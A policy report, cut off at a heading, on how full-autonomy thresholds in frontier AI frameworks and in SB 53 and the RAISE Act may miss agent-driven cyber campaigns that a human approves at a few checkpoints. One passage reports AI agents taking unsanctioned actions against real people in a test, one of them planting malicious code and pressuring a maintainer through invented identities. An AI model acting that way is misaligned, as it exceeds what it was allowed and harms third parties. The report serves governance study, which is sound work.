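# Minimal human involvement as a gap in AI risk thresholds that require full autonomy

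## What full-autonomy thresholds are and what they can miss

A full-autonomy threshold is a rule that applies only when an AI system can carry out, or has carried out, a harmful operation with no human involved. AI companies include such thresholds in their safety policies, and some laws contain a similar condition. If a person runs dozens of AI-driven break-ins and approves a few steps in each, the rule may not apply, however much damage the break-ins cause, because a human is still involved.

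### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The company policies are called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable current models. A framework is a developer's published rules for which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 the evaluation group METR had counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The companies adopted them voluntarily, but lawmakers have since built on them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws based partly on these frameworks.

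Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes a level of ability that, once a model reaches it, requires set safeguards or a halt. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares several kinds of threshold. A developer can easily measure the computing power that went into a model, but small models may turn out dangerous and large ones harmless. An estimate of risk, such as the probability of a certain number of deaths or amount of damage, comes closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators set limits this way, but they have long records of how aircraft fail, and nobody has such records for AI. Capability falls between these two measures, since a developer can test for it today. The Forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after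 its release, which matters a good deal for the gap this report examines.

Most full-autonomy thresholds for misuse concern cyberattacks, though METR also quotes full-automation wording from thresholds on AI research and from one on biological and chemical weapons.

The consequences of crossing a threshold depend on the framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Critical level for cybersecurity is the clearest example of a full-autonomy threshold, because one of its two alternative conditions requires the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "without human intervention".

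In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response to both events, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On September 1 the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Two days later it released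 the model, at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. By then it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Crossing a threshold has less strict consequences at Anthropic. The first version of its policy included a promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a table that lists "capability or usage" thresholds alongside the measures Anthropic plans to take itself and those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide measures on its own.

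### Three invented campaigns

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. A campaign is a set of harmful operations coordinated for one purpose, usually against several targets. The operator is the person who starts, steers or approves the agents' work. A checkpoint is a point where the agents wait for the operator's decision before continuing.

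An end-to-end operation covers every stage, from choosing a way in to achieving the goal, whether or not a person takes part. Agents can handle every stage of a break-in and still stop between stages for a person's approval. It is easy to confuse "end-to-end" with "without a human."

Now suppose that someone wants to steal confidential files from companies.

In case A, a person does the hacking and asks an AI for advice. The AI might explain an error message or suggest where a program stores its passwords. The person types every command, and the AI never interacts directly with a target.

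In case B, one operator runs agents against 30 targets. The agents look for weaknesses, write the code to exploit them, move through the network and copy the files. They stop at five checkpoints for each target, where the operator spends six minutes reading and approving what they propose. The operator therefore spends half an hour per target and 15 hours on the whole campaign, or about two working days.

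In case C, a person states the goal and does nothing more. The agents choose how to gain access, handle any problems and deliver the files.

A threshold that requires full autonomy covers C. It excludes A, as its drafters presumably intended, but on a strict reading it also excludes B, because a human intervened 150 times. Yet the human contribution in B looks much closer to that in C than to that in A, and the 30 companies could lose exactly the same files in B as in C.

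Whether a threshold leaves out B depends on its wording. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the Critical level in plain language as the model being able to do these things "without a person guiding each step". The operator in B guides hardly any of the steps, so this description arguably fits a model working as in B, while the formal text arguably does not.

B is hypothetical but plausible. In a September 2025 espionage campaign, AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and humans did the rest. Outside crime, people already run more agents than anyone could follow closely. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents where humans were "welcome to observe". Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts run by about 17,000 people, an average of nearly ninety each. Posting on a website is far easier than breaking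 into a company, so this is weak evidence of how many targets an attacker could handle, but it suggests that one person running many agents is not unusual.

### Classifying a model and classifying a use

A threshold in a company framework classifies a model, normally before release, while a campaign is something a person later does with a model. The differences between the two determine where the gap is.

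Suppose a developer tests a model that can do everything in C, finds that it crosses the threshold and adds the safeguards. Those safeguards hinder every attacker, including a cautious one who would rather approve each stage, as in B. There is no gap in this case, because the model crosses the threshold however people choose to work with it.

A weaker model might get stuck a few times on each target and need a person to choose how to proceed. It would fail the test for C and stay below the threshold, but it would be good enough for B. This leaves a gap, because an attacker could run the campaign with a model that lacks the threshold's safeguards, though it may have other safeguards. OpenAI's High level covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Under that framework, a model good enough for B might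 well face safeguards before deployment and escape only the extra requirements of the Critical level. A framework with only a full-autonomy threshold would require no safeguards for the same model.

Rules can also classify incidents, meaning what happened in a particular campaign. A rule that counts only attacks without human oversight may exclude B because the operator gave approvals, even if the attack used the stronger model, which could have managed alone. Developers already classify models and incidents separately. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, staff test models before deployment to sort them into risk tiers, and use a different procedure for incidents discovered afterwards. Rewriting the tiers to include B would not by itself change which incidents anyone must report.

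In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared the main developers' cyber thresholds. They found that many do not specify whether to assess the model's ability on its own or when used by an attacker, or how skilled that attacker should be. The researchers warn that developers who test a model without an expert operating it may underestimate the risk. They also object to strict yes-or-no cut-offs. A full-autonomy cut-off puts a model that needs five short approvals per target in the same "no" category as a model that needs constant help.

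The operator in B has practical reasons to stay involved that have nothing to do with evading the threshold. Agents make mistakes, one clumsy move can alert a target, and a thief may want to choose what to steal. Attackers would also gain little by adding approvals to make a campaign look less autonomous, because the duties fall on the developer, who classified the model before the campaign began. Approving a few steps cannot move the model back under a threshold. It could at most change how somebody classifies the incident later, which an attacker has little reason to care about.

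### Why drafters choose autonomy as a trigger

If autonomy leaves this gap, why use it? The reasons are good ones.

Developers can test whether a model meets a full-autonomy threshold. Testers give the model a goal and the necessary tools, then see whether it reaches the goal without help. The result does not depend on a human helper's skill, as it would if the test allowed some human involvement. An uplift threshold, defined by how much more harm people can do with the model than without it, requires a comparison group and a decision about how much help counts as "meaningful", a word that Jackson and colleagues single out as too vague.

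Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that those flaws might have been in its training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well on these too, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts had it target a hardened browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file.

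Even so, the verdict was partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI says it bases such decisions on all the evidence together, and warns that a model can pass some of the tests without having reached the threshold. The threshold still seems easier to test than the alternatives.

Full autonomy is also the point where skilled labour stops limiting attacks. Good hackers are scarce, and each can handle only so many targets. Once a model can attack without human help, the number of attacks depends on money and computing power, which an attacker can add much faster than trained people. This fits the purpose of OpenAI's Critical level, which *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves for capabilities that could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm".

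Most of the labour has already gone by B, but the remaining half hour per target is still a limit, and C has no such limit. Much depends on how much skill the six minutes require. If only an expert can tell a sound proposal from one that will set off an alarm, the number of available experts still limits the number of attacks. If anybody could press "approve", skilled labour stopped mattering some time before full autonomy, and the threshold comes too late.

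Loss of control is another risk, and it requires no attacker. A model that can run a whole operation without a person can also run one that nobody asked for. OpenAI therefore counts two pathways to severe cyber harm from a model like Astra: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

There is evidence for the second of these worries. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Of 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer in charge, who refused. The attempts failed, and results from one test setting don't give a rate for ordinary use. But a model that stalls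 without its operator is much less of a worry in this respect, even if it is useful to a criminal. This is probably the best reason to keep a full-autonomy threshold even where another threshold deals with B.

Finally, a threshold set at full autonomy avoids burdening ordinary assisted work. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester who lets agents probe a network and approves each stage works just as the operator in B does, but with permission. If any model useful for such work crossed the threshold, the heaviest safeguards could apply to a great many models and their honest users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks with no apparent connection to security. This is a strong argument against attaching Critical-level duties to every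 model that could serve in B, but a much weaker one against attaching lighter duties to the same models.

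## How to read the autonomy condition in company frameworks

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) reports that every company in the Forum has published a framework naming advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, and that setting thresholds for them can be difficult. The companies word their thresholds quite differently. Some leave out case B, some include it, and careful readers could disagree about whether the rest do.

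### A procedure for reading a threshold

First check the version and date, because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic (2026) lists three versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect between late April and early July 2026. Then look for four things in the text:

1. The act, meaning what the model must be able to do. Finding a flaw in a program is a different act from running a whole break-in.
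2. The target. A threshold about well-defended systems may not apply to a model that can only break into badly defended ones.
3. The words about humans, such as "autonomously" or "without human intervention". Some thresholds have none.
4. The connectives. "Or" means that one alternative is enough. "Including by" and "e.g." introduce examples, so a model can also meet the threshold in some other way.

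The last step is to apply the text to cases A, B and C. Thresholds classify models, so it helps to imagine the weakest model that could do the AI's share of the work in each case. In A, that model can give good technical advice. In B, it can handle every stage but sometimes gets stuck, so a person has to choose or correct something at five points per target. In C, it can do the work given only a goal.

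Someone always picks the goal and starts the agents, even in C. If that counted as human intervention, no model could ever meet a threshold that rules intervention out, so the sensible reading is that it doesn't count.

Preparation is harder to classify. Suppose the operator in B spends the same 15 hours before the launch, writing a detailed plan of attack that the agents then follow without stopping or any intervention. This campaign probably fits "without human intervention", but it doesn't fit "given only a goal" because the plan contains far more expertise than a goal does. A drafter who uses either phrase should specify which preparations count as human involvement.

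Approvals raise a similar problem. "Intervention" could mean any human action that the agents have to wait for, in which case B has 150 of them. It could also mean an action that changes what the agents do. Then only the refusals and corrections count, and an operator who approved everything would never have intervened.

### OpenAI's High level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still at version 2, from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. It did not mention any change to the wording on human involvement.

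A model reaches High for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The definition gives two examples after the words "including by". One is automating end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent defences). The other is automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" (flaws an attacker could really use).

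The main clause concerns whether the model removes a bottleneck, not how much humans are involved. In B, the model removes most of one. If a skilled hacker working alone would need 40 hours per company, an operator who needs half an hour per company can handle 80 in the same time. B arguably also matches both examples, since the agents cover every stage and find and exploit the flaws themselves.

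High probably covers a model just good enough for B, though OpenAI could have made this clearer. A strict reader could argue that "automating" means automating completely, and that half an hour per target is still a bottleneck, but two other parts of the framework count against this. OpenAI introduces its thresholds as descriptions of what a system could "help someone do" as well as what it could do "on its own". It also has a separate research category, Long-range Autonomy, for models that can carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human". Much of that category would be redundant if High already required a model to work alone.

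A is probably outside the autonomy condition. The person still types every command, so one hacker can't attack many more targets than before. The exception would be advice good enough to turn many novices into competent hackers, because more attackers can also mean more attacks.

OpenAI has very large harms in mind here: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Stealing files from 30 companies causes far less harm than that. The model in B still counts as High because the level describes an ability, and other people could use it against many more targets.

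### OpenAI's Critical level

The Critical level for cybersecurity has two alternatives, joined by "OR", which we call here the exploit clause and the goal clause.

The exploit clause covers zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model with suitable tools satisfies this clause if, without human intervention, it can find such flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits of every severity for them. A model satisfies the goal clause if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when "given only a high level desired goal".

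Both clauses fit the view that launching doesn't count as intervention. The goal clause explicitly allows a person to supply the goal, and the exploit clause refers to a "tool-augmented" model, so somebody must have supplied the tools.

Under the exploit clause, the answer for B depends on where the checkpoints fall. The clause covers finding flaws and building exploits, but not moving through a network or copying files. If all five checkpoints come after the agents have a working exploit, the model has done the relevant act alone, and the 150 approvals don't change the answer. But if it gets stuck halfway through building the exploit and needs a hint from an expert, it doesn't meet the autonomy condition. Someone who knows only that "a human approved several steps" can't tell which of these happened.

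The goal clause covers the whole attack, so every checkpoint matters. A bare "yes" from the operator arguably adds permission but no strategy, so the model still devised everything from the goal. That argument holds only for a strong model whose operator happens to be cautious. A model just good enough for B needs the operator's choices and corrections, which supply part of the strategy, so the word "only" in the clause excludes it.

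Critical requires more than autonomy. Suppose a model can steal files from 30 ordinary companies without help, using well-known flaws. This is case C, but the model satisfies neither clause, because it builds no zero-day exploits and its strategy isn't novel. In the rest of this section, C counts as meeting Critical only if the targets are hardened and the methods are new.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for biological and chemical weapons if it can do either of two things. One is to complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention", a phrase the cyber version also uses. The other is to "enable an expert" to develop a highly dangerous new threat, so a model that needs a skilled partner can still reach Critical in biology. The cyber version has no such alternative, which is the gap in OpenAI's framework.

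News reports are a poor substitute for the formal text. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Critical as the level for a model that can "independently" find and exploit zero-day flaws across many well-defended systems. This summarizes the exploit clause fairly but omits the goal clause. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* describes High models as ones that could "assist" with complex intrusions. A involves exactly this kind of model, so anyone relying on the article would think High is much broader than it is.

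### The cost of being High and not Critical

When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI has to meet its High standard for security controls. It needs safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. It also commits to helping improve cyberdefence policies and tools.

At Critical, the framework's table gives one instruction: halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. (OpenAI's later finding that its Astra model was Critical put this to the test.)

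A model just good enough for B would most likely be rated High rather than Critical, so OpenAI could keep developing it. This leaves a fairly narrow gap, and its size in practice depends on how well the High safeguards stop someone like the operator in B.

### OpenAI's three cyber tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers. Each has a description and a set of examples.

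Tier 1 is for models that offer about as much as public sources do, or that give "material technical assistance" with known methods of attack. A belongs in this tier. Tier 2 reuses most of the High wording but adds who benefits, describing a model that provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing bottlenecks. Tier 3 repeats the two Critical clauses almost word for word.

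The examples change the reading somewhat. Those for Tier 2 include "goal oriented campaigns", whether long and stealthy or short and aggressive, and operations consistent enough to scale up the damage. That describes B well. The examples for Tier 3 include "sustained end-to-end operations without human intervention". This applies the no-intervention condition to the whole operation, whereas the Preparedness Framework applies it only to building exploits. If the examples guide how OpenAI applies the tier, B is further from Tier 3 than from Critical.

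One of the examples in Tier 1, "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations", sounds like B. It presumably refers to a campaign that people run with some AI help, since the tier's description is about assistance. But someone who matched cases to examples without reading the descriptions could put B in the lowest tier.

OpenAI tailors its measures to each model instead of attaching a fixed list of duties to each tier. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if not, holds back deployment until further measures reduce it. The line between Tiers 2 and 3 therefore matters less than the line between High and Critical. It is also harder for outsiders to work out the consequences of a wrong classification.

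OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. This caution could help when the doubt is about what a borderline model can do, but not when everyone agrees that the model needs five approvals per target and the doubt is about whether an approval counts as intervention.

### How Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy level

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set two cyber levels. A model reached "Cyber autonomy level 1" if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak defences. It reached "Cyber enablement level 1" if it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure.

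B could fall between the two levels. On a strict reading, the words "fully automating" exclude it from the autonomy level. The enablement level doesn't require autonomy, but it does require an amateur operator and severe attacks. A competent criminal who used agents to rob 30 poorly defended companies would meet neither condition. This is an odd result, because B is cheap and works at scale, and Google DeepMind justified the autonomy level by the worry that automation would make attacks on such organisations much cheaper and allow them at scale. It pointed out that people with limited expertise can already carry out these attacks.

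Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) kept the name "autonomy" but changed the requirement. A model now reached the level if people could use it to "drastically reduce the cost (e.g. through full automation)" of end-to-end attacks on weakly defended organisations. Because of the "e.g.", full automation was now an example rather than a condition, so the definition covered B.

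The other level, now called "uplift", covered significant help with high-impact attacks, enough to cut overall costs by "an order of magnitude or more" (at least tenfold). For B, the operator spends half an hour per target, so labour falls at least tenfold if the same attack would otherwise take five hours or more, which seems likely for a serious break-in. Because the threshold refers to overall costs, a full calculation would also include what the operator pays to run the agents.

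Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) removed the autonomy level. The one remaining level, "Cyber uplift level 1", is for a model that provides enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind gave no reason for the removal in that document or in the list of changes for version 3.1, the current text. One guess is that the autonomy level no longer seemed necessary once both levels were about cost.

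Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), human approval makes no difference, so B and C get the same result if they do the same damage. The baseline is a world without generative AI, so the threshold doesn't rise as criminals get used to weaker models.

The old autonomy level was the one that covered large numbers of attacks on weak targets, but the current level refers to high-impact attacks and severe harm. Expected harm can be added up across many small thefts, but "high impact" seems to describe each attack separately, so 30 modest thefts might not qualify however the operator carried them out. Version 3.1 introduced a lower kind of level for harm that is significant but not severe, which would suit such campaigns. So far, Google DeepMind has set these levels for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and misalignment, but not for cyber.

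A model that reaches the cyber level needs stronger protection against theft. Before releasing it, Google DeepMind must also have safeguards against misuse and a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has made the risk acceptable. The framework treats a model that reaches no level as an acceptable risk for release, so a model that falls just short of the cyber level, and reaches no other, does not have to meet these requirements.

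The same framework still uses full automation as a threshold elsewhere. One of its levels for AI research concerns a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" trying to improve AI capabilities. But a lower level covers AI that has substantially accelerated progress, whether or not people remain involved. A full-autonomy threshold does little harm when the framework also has a lower threshold like this one.

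### Meta's outcome-based thresholds

Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, describes scenarios that could lead to them, and asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

The first of Meta's three cyber outcomes is a much cheaper or easier attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In its scenario, which is very close to B, an AI system substantially contributes to breaking into an organisation with typical defences, perhaps to steal all of a company's critical intellectual property, at significantly less cost or time than without frontier AI. Approvals don't affect whether a model meets this test. A model just good enough for B would meet it if the losses were large enough, though Meta doesn't say how large a loss must be to count as "significant". Even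 A could meet it if the advice saved the hacker a great deal of time.

The second outcome is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-day flaws in popular software. Meta counts only flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, on average. Again there is no explicit condition on human involvement, although "automated" could be read as one. The third outcome is large-scale fraud and extortion.

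Meta's framework uses the phrase "minimal human intervention" only in its examples of capabilities that could enable the fraud scenario, such as moving stolen money through chains of accounts. Even if Meta treated the phrase as a condition, "minimal" would allow an operator to make a few decisions.

Two risk levels trigger safeguards. A model is High if its deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario, and Meta may then deploy it only with measures that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". A model is Critical if continued development could itself contribute to a scenario, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta can't mitigate that risk in the planned setting. B would normally be High rather than Critical, since a large enough team of human hackers could steal the same files. The same is true of C, so in this framework giving up the last few approvals doesn't by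 itself move a model to a higher level.

Testing could still reintroduce the gap. The example capabilities for the first outcome include "autonomous offensive operations", meaning the ability to plan and run an entire intrusion into a hardened network without setting off alarms. If Meta's evaluators tested only for that, a model just good enough for B would fail, and they might wrongly conclude that it contributes little. Meta also lists uplift studies among its methods, and these should show how much such a model helps an operator.

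### Anthropic and METR's template

Anthropic has a voluntary framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for complying with California's SB 53. When it announced the compliance framework, Anthropic described a tiered system for assessing capabilities in several areas, including cyber offence. The announcement doesn't define the tiers, so we can't tell from it how Anthropic would classify B. We also can't infer much from the existence of tiers, since OpenAI's tiers have an autonomy condition at the top but not in the middle.

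Developers who have not yet written a framework may start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which anyone can copy for free. The sample cyber tier in the August 2025 draft differed in kind from the company texts. It covered a model that "could autonomously execute damaging cyberattacks" at no more than the cost of hiring human experts for the same work. On a strict reading, the word "autonomously" excludes B.

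The draft then turned this into a test that requires the model to solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This is a different requirement, because a model used as in B could pass the test without being able to complete a single attack "autonomously". Five checkpoints divide a break-in into at most six stretches of unaided work. If an expert would need 48 hours for the whole break-in and the stretches are equal, each would take an expert eight hours. The test is better than the wording here, and a developer who copied both would have to decide which one to apply.

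METR didn't present the sample tier as a recommendation, and in a note beside it referred developers to sources for tiers based on uplift "rather than full automation". A company that copied the tier and ignored the note would have the worst version of the gap, with a full-autonomy threshold and no lower one.

### Where the gap exists

In the current frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the gap exists at OpenAI's Critical level and in the matching Tier 3. OpenAI's High level and Tier 2 probably catch a model just good enough for B, so it escapes only the stricter treatment at the top. Google DeepMind and Meta have no autonomy condition in their cyber thresholds, so they don't have this gap. Under their frameworks, B can still fall outside the thresholds if the harm is too small, but C would fall outside for the same reason.

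| Current text | Words about humans | Case A | Case B | Case C | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, High | None | Probably outside | Probably covered | Covered | Security controls; misuse safeguards before release; misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, Critical | "Without human intervention" or "given only a high level desired goal" | Outside | Probably outside, unless the model builds zero-day exploits for many critical systems unaided | Covered if the targets are hardened and the methods new | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-standard safeguards |
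| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | None in Tiers 1 and 2; same as Critical in Tier 3 | Tier 1 | Probably Tier 2 | Tier 3 if the targets are hardened and the methods new | Deployment only if OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, Cyber uplift level 1 | None | Covered only if the advice adds severe expected harm | Covered if attacks are high-impact and the added harm severe | Same as B | Stronger protection against theft; safeguards and a safety case before release |
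| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, High | None in the threshold; "minimal human intervention" in examples for fraud | Covered only if the advice contributes substantially | Covered if losses are significant | Same as B | Deployment only with measures that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

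## How laws define the absence of meaningful human involvement

California and New York have both passed laws with a poorly chosen phrase that may leave out case B. Such a phrase tends to last longer in a statute than in a developer's own framework, which the developer can reword at any time.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, regulates developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of the duties that matter here depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does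 one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" (the conduct limb).
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the definition, advice can therefore create a catastrophic risk if it concerns one of these weapons, but not if it concerns hacking. Case A falls outside the definition no matter how good the advice is.

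Case C satisfies the conduct limb, as long as launching the agents doesn't count as intervention. The damage must also exceed $1 billion in total, an average of about $33 million for each of the 30 companies. Intangible property counts, so stolen trade secrets could contribute to the total, but a fall in a company's share price could not.

Even then, a court might treat each break-in as a separate incident, so the threshold would be met only if a single company lost more than $1 billion. Under that reading, a campaign that cost each of the 30 companies $50 million would do $1.5 billion of damage, but no incident would count as catastrophic. For campaigns against many targets, the single-incident condition may well exclude more cases than the autonomy condition does, and it excludes C as easily as B.

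An earlier draft of the bill had neither problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 hearing analysis, describes a version that covered models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", regardless of autonomy. For theft and extortion, that version required only that the model act with "limited human intervention". The harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and 30 break-ins with one purpose are surely a scheme. All three cases would have qualified if the damage was large enough.

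By September, the bill no longer included the broader wording. According to the committee's analysis that month, legislators had narrowed the bill in several ways to address opponents' concerns, including by "narrowing and refining various definitions".

### Is the supervision in case B meaningful?

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". If B causes more than $1 billion in damage and counts as one incident, the only open question is whether it had meaningful human involvement.

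One argument for leaving B out is that, in ordinary language, a manager who signed off an employee's work at five stages, and could refuse each time, would be supervising it. Another is that the conduct limb requires oversight, intervention and supervision all to be absent, so a meaningful amount of any one would exclude the campaign.

The drafting history supports the same reading. The Legislature replaced "limited human intervention", a phrase that describes B well, with a stricter one, so a court could infer that lawmakers meant to exclude campaigns like B. The comparison with crimes "committed by a human" also suggests that they were worried about harm that no person carried out, whereas B has an obvious culprit.

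On the other side, "meaningful" must exclude some kinds of oversight, or the Legislature could have written "no human oversight". It most naturally excludes an operator who glances at each proposal and always approves it. Courts must interpret the Act liberally in line with its purposes, and the Act's findings include AI-enabled hacking and malicious use among the dangers. Elsewhere in the Act, "oversight" means a safeguard, since developers must address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A thief checking that the theft is going well isn't providing oversight in that sense. This argument is weaker for "intervention", which has no such protective meaning.

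The answer could also depend on how the conduct is divided. The whole break-in includes the approvals, but nobody was involved in what the agents did between two checkpoints. Counting only the time between checkpoints would bring in nearly any use of agents, since people rarely watch them continuously, so the condition would exclude very little.

The first reading looks stronger if the operator understands the proposals and sometimes changes them, and the second if the operator approves them without considering them. Either operator would give 150 approvals and spend 15 hours, so those figures alone aren't enough to tell whether the Act covers B.

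### What depends on the answer in California

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they reduce that risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. If B falls outside the definition, a developer could meet all these requirements without checking whether a model is good enough for B.

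A company can still choose a broader threshold, as OpenAI probably did with its High level. If the company then fails to comply with its own framework, it violates the Act and faces a penalty of up to $1 million, so the Act may cover B indirectly. The company could argue that the Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, and that anything beyond those is voluntary.

Incident reporting depends more directly on the answer. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has 15 days to report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Suppose an operator working as in B causes $2 billion of damage at one company. If the approvals count as meaningful supervision, the developer doesn't have to report the attack under this heading. The attack also fits poorly under the other headings, which cover death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or loss of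 control, and models that deceive their developer. The agents in B do what the operator wants.

The Act also protects employees responsible for managing these incidents if they report a serious danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The vagueness may help these employees, because they need only "reasonable cause" to believe the danger exists. Since B arguably counts, an employee who reports a model good enough for B has a fair claim to protection.

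None of these duties forbids a developer from releasing a model. If the definition leaves out B, the state and the public lose information about the risk, but no mandatory safeguard disappears.

### New York and the federal proposals

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition, including the conduct limb, the figures and the single-incident condition. The governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

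Both readings of B also apply here, but the duties are somewhat stricter. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Each repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

New York is also more likely than California to clarify the condition. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act, and could presumably use them to explain what "meaningful" requires. From 2028, the office must also publish an annual report with any amendments it recommends. California's Department of Technology conducts a yearly review of which models and developers the state's law should cover, but that review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk.

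The same wording may spread to federal law. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the company's June proposal for federal rules, recommends a definition of catastrophic risk "in line with" SB 53. It separately lists offensive cyber operations among four risks that developers should test for and report on, with no condition on autonomy. Because the proposal ties incident reports to harm from a catastrophic risk, a law based on it might require a developer to assess whether its system is capable enough for a campaign like B, but not to report such a campaign.

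The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, goes a little further. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported its introduction on 23 July. The bill keeps the conduct limb without the word "supervision" and adds cyber weapons to the limb on assistance with weapons, which has no autonomy condition. If the code that the agents write in B is a "cyber weapon", the approvals would make no difference, and even the adviser in A could qualify by helping to write such code. The bill's list of definitions doesn't include "cyber weapon", so the term's meaning could be disputed. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from advanced AI developers,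 a description that fits the FRONTIER Act.

### The EU's approach to cyber offence

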